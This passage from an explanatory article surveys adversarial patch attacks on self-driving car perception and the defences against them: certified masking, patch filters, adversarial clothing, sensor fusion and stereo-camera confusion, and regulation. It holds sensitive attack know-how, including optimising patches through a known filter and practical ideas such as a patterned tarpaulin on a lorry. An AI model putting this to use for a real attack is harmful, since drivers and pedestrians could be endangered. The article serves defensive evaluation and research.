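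The attacker could try to defeat this check with a patch that produces a third answer, "yield", when columns 1–4 are covered. The program would then keep those columns covered and add the other masks. The mask over columns 7–10 hides the patch and changes the answer to "stop", so "yield" fails the check.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With four masks, that makes ten cases, four with one mask and six with two. If the classifier is right in all ten, the mask that hides the patch always gives the right answer and passes the check, while any wrong answer fails the check under at least one mask.

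On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unpatched images correctly, and for 62.1% of images it was provably correct against any single square patch covering 2% of the image. The other images may also withstand real patches, but there is no guarantee. Researchers need an image's correct label to certify it, so they can do so only on labelled test sets. A car using PatchCleanser's masking could not check whether the guarantee held for a given camera frame.

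### What the guarantee covers on a road

A proof that covers patches up to 2% of the image allows only a small patch on a road sign. In a picture cropped to a stop sign 76 centimetres wide, 2% is a patch about 11 centimetres square. The smallest patch that Hingun and colleagues tested on road signs was about 25 centimetres square, or 11% of such a crop. In a full camera frame the limit allows a larger patch, but the patch fills more of the frame as the car approaches. With a 1,000-pixel focal length and a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, a panel 2 metres square on the back of a truck fills more than 2% of the frame once the car is within about 10 metres, and the proof no longer applies. A designer can cover larger patches by using larger masks, but this lowers accuracy.

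The guarantee also mostly concerns classification, whereas a car first has to find the object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended masking to detectors. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, covering first one side and then the other. Some of these partial images exclude the patch, whatever its size or shape, and the detector can find the object in them if enough of the object remains.

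The program then merges the boxes from all the half-images with those from the full image. It drops a box from a half-image as a duplicate only if a box from the full image covers more than a share τ of it. This rule limits how much an attacker can gain by planting a misleading box. Let m be the area of the box from the half-image, o the part of it that lies outside the real object, and g the object's area. The final output must then contain a box that covers more than

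(τ × m − o) / g

of the object. For example, take an object of area 100 and a box of area 65, of which 5 lies outside the object. With τ = 0.6, the result is (39 − 5)/100, so some box in the output covers more than 34% of the object.

ObjectSeeker lost about 1% of its performance on ordinary images. It certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defence against hiding attacks. But DetectorGuard had certified only about 10% of objects on COCO, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object.

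The proof covers hiding attacks but not appearing attacks. The masking may even help an attacker who wants the car to detect a false stop sign, because the program keeps a box even if it appears in only one half-image. The memory for signs in some production cars has a similar drawback.

Speed is the other obstacle. With 30 lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker has to run the detector on 120 half-images and the full image. If each run takes 10 milliseconds and the car does them one after another, each frame takes 1.2 seconds. At 30 mph, the car covers 16 metres in that time, slightly more than its stopping distance under hard braking. Parallel hardware would help, but according to the 2023 survey, the most accurate certified defences add 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

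Later work has partly eased these limits, mainly for classifiers. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's internal features instead of the image, to save computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, certify an alarm instead of a correct answer, including for images that the classifier already gets wrong. *MRCert* (2026) is aimed at images that already contain a patch when the system receives them.

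An alarm is a weaker safeguard in a car than in a laboratory. If the car brakes or hands over control whenever the alarm sounds, an attacker can use a patch to trigger that response. According to the 2023 survey, these defences can also raise many false alarms on clean images.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Filters look for a patch, then blur it, black it out or paint over it before the detector runs. Some search for a property that patches tend to have, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Others use a second network trained on examples of patches, or a generative model trained on ordinary images.

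*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine filters on 11 detectors, using patches that hide people. For five of the filters, the table gives the average precision for detecting people. The "lowest" column gives each filter's worst result across all combinations of detector and patch.

| Filter | What it looks for | Mean | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
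| None | – | 31% | – | – |
| SAC | Shapes like the patches it learned from | 61% | 21% | 44 ms |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 72% | 30% | 832 ms |
| NAPGuard | Regions like the patches it learned from | 76% | 47% | 459 ms |
| PAD | Regions that don't fit the rest of the image | 76% | 41% | About 30 s |
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary images | 77% | 56% | 71 ms |

Filters clearly help against patches that were not designed to defeat them. But a filter has only 50 milliseconds to process each frame from a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. On the hardware in this test, only SAC was that fast, and it was among the weaker filters. NutNet was close enough that it might keep up on a faster computer.

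Filters also outperformed the certified defences in a direct comparison. Against one patch, YOLOv3's average precision was 32% without a defence, 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet. The patch came from T-SEA, an attack that does not try to evade defences, so the result is weak evidence of how NutNet would perform against an attacker who had studied it. ObjectSeeker's proof covers such an attacker, but only for the objects it certifies.

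An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the optimisation:

p* = arg min_p E[ L( f( D(x_p) ), t ) ]

Here x_p is the image containing patch p, D is the filter and f is the detector. The attacker computes gradients through both D and f, so the search finds patterns that the filter does not remove. LGS is easy to evade this way because it detects abrupt changes, which the smoothness penalty that many attackers already use reduces. SAC also failed against attackers who took it into account.

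PAD held up better, because it relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to compute gradients through. This is weak reassurance, since an attacker may find another way to search for a patch. Zmask and Jedi are more promising because they look for features that a patch needs to work. Zmask detects unusually strong responses inside the network, and Jedi detects a high density of visual information. A patch that avoids these features loses some of its effect on the detector, but both filters were among the weakest on average against ordinary patches.

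A patch that looks natural is harder to find. Against one made to resemble an ordinary picture, SAC didn't improve average precision and NutNet added only 7 percentage points. But that patch was also much weaker, and the detectors had an average precision of 73% even without a defence. Filters trained on example patches are also less reliable against unfamiliar ones. With SAC, average precision was 4% on one type of patch missing from its training data. It rose to 71% after the researchers retrained SAC on a broader collection that still didn't include that type.

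In tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. This failure is the most worrying one. It required no sophisticated attacker, and in a car it would have the same effect as a hiding attack on pedestrians.

### When the patch is no longer small

Masks and filters both work better when the patch covers a small part of its target. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested larger patches in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. The first defence they tested limits how strongly any region can activate the network's features. With patches of the usual size, the detector's average precision stayed above 53% with the defence, compared with 37% without it. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and tall and optimised it against the defence, the protection disappeared.

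They then optimised a pattern against several defended detectors at once and printed it on a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. Without a defence, the Faster R-CNN detector missed them in 96% of frames. With each of nine defences, including SAC, LGS, Jedi and NAPGuard, it still missed them in more than 64% of frames.

This is strong evidence that the defences' success against small patches does not carry over to large ones. The attack's success rate may overstate the danger, though, because a frame could count as a miss even if the detector drew a box around part of the person. The experiment also involved no car, and an attacker would have to persuade a pedestrian to wear the clothes. A patterned tarpaulin on the back of a lorry would be a more practical way to cover a large area, and these results give no reason to think the nine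 defences would work against it.

### Asking another sensor

A car can also check what its camera detects against earlier frames and its location. Trackers already filter out brief errors, and in Wong and colleagues' tests, rules based on GPS overrode the steering patches. A stored map could do the same for signs. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera detects none, the car can stop anyway. However, the car can't use the map to distinguish a false sign from a temporary one that a road crew put up that morning, and a car that always follows the map will miss real changes.

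Lidar can help catch camera errors about shape, because a flat print doesn't hide a truck from the laser, but it helps much less with reading signs. It can measure the shape of a speed limit sign, but the difference between a limit of 35 and one of 85 is in the paint. Some cars also don't carry lidar. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla deliberately omits both lidar and radar.

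A car with both a camera and lidar is still vulnerable to an attacker who can build an object instead of printing a pattern. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed a solid object to evade both sensors together. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this attack, called MSF-ADV, among physical attacks. An object's shape determines where the laser pulses bounce back and how it looks to the camera, so an attacker who controls the shape can search for one that both models miss.

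Such an object is a different threat from a sticker because the attacker has to make it and leave it in the road, where it would be an obstacle even if it had not been optimised. Gilmer and colleagues' question about whether an attacker has simpler means applies here too, although an ordinary block of concrete would probably show up in the lidar data. Cao's attack shows that deception is possible even with two sensors, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants to hide an existing truck or pedestrian with a flat print.

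### Stripes that confuse a pair of cameras

A second camera is cheaper than lidar and can also measure distance. The software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted sideways between them. This shift, the disparity d, gives the distance:

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the space between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels.

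The calculation depends on matching the right points, and a repeating pattern makes the match ambiguous. If stripes repeat every 10 pixels in the image, a stripe in the left image matches the right image equally well at shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels. These correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, and the stripes alone don't show which is correct.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. According to the announcement, this weakness affects several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and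 AI models. Rampazzi notes that striped fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it would occur on a road. According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating a pattern within a small patch hardly changed the result, with the software estimating 7.1 metres for a surface 7 metres away. A few stripes evidently don't fool every stereo camera, though both findings may be right, since they come from different patterns and systems.

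Attackers can also optimise a pattern for stereo. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole object with a texture that made its estimated depth blend into the background. In a complete perception system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty paths, which are more dangerous than unnecessary braking.

Stereo cameras therefore provide weaker confirmation than their number suggests. A second sensor is useful when it fails for different reasons than the first, but stereo cameras look at the same surface in the same light. The software also combines their images into a single estimate, so an error in one can spoil the result. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Within the resulting streak of glare, the system reported a surface 21 metres away as being 2 metres away. This attack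 requires touching the car, which a patch attack doesn't, but the result shows that a clean second view does not automatically correct a bad first one.

Rampazzi's team also developed defences and tested them in simulation and with a real vehicle. One changes the conventional software so that it recognises a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong match, and another modifies the AI models. This approach has an advantage over filters that learn from examples because it targets the cause of the ambiguity and should also work on a fence. It would not stop a patch from hiding a stop sign from a detector.

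### What the rules ask of carmakers

Vehicle rules address the problem through carmakers' procedures. UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, to assess the risks to each type of vehicle and to test the protections it chooses. The threats it lists are mostly break-ins through servers, software updates or connections to the car. It sets no specific test with altered signs or road markings, so whether a carmaker runs one depends largely on its own risk assessment. That assessment can easily leave out a sticker on a sign, because the attack doesn't involve breaking into the car's systems.

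ISO/SAE 21434, the main engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, likewise describes a process for analysing threats and does not prescribe particular attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It gives makers a framework for arguing that an AI component is safe enough, but sets no pass mark for detecting patched signs. A maker could comply with all three without ever driving a car past an adversarial patch. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues hoped that certified robustness would become a standard for vehicles, but noted that the proofs covered only parts of perception, not a whole driving system.

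### What a successful defence would have to show

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score defences on whether they run in real time, adapt to new attacks, are interpretable and use few resources. These requirements are sensible for a component, but a defence for a car must also change the outcome of a drive.

A convincing test would give the attackers full access to the system, including the defence's code, and let them use several patches, large patches and natural-looking ones. The researchers would carry out the closed-track drives proposed earlier, with the defence running on the car's own computer at normal speed, and count missed stops, collisions and unnecessary braking. They would test hiding and appearing attacks separately, because a change that prevents one can make the other easier. They would also drive an undefended car on the same routes to confirm that the patches are dangerous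 without the defence.

If the undefended car often failed under attack and the defended car completed 300 independent drives under the same attacks without failing, we could be 95% confident that the defended car's true failure rate under those attacks was below about 1%. A different team should then try to break the defence, because the attacks its builders think of are usually ones it already stops.

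The defended car would also need many hours of testing on ordinary roads. At 20 frames a second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a filter that wrongly alters one frame in a thousand would do so 72 times an hour. If some of those errors erased a pedestrian from the image for long enough to matter, the defence could cause more harm than the rare attack it was meant to prevent.
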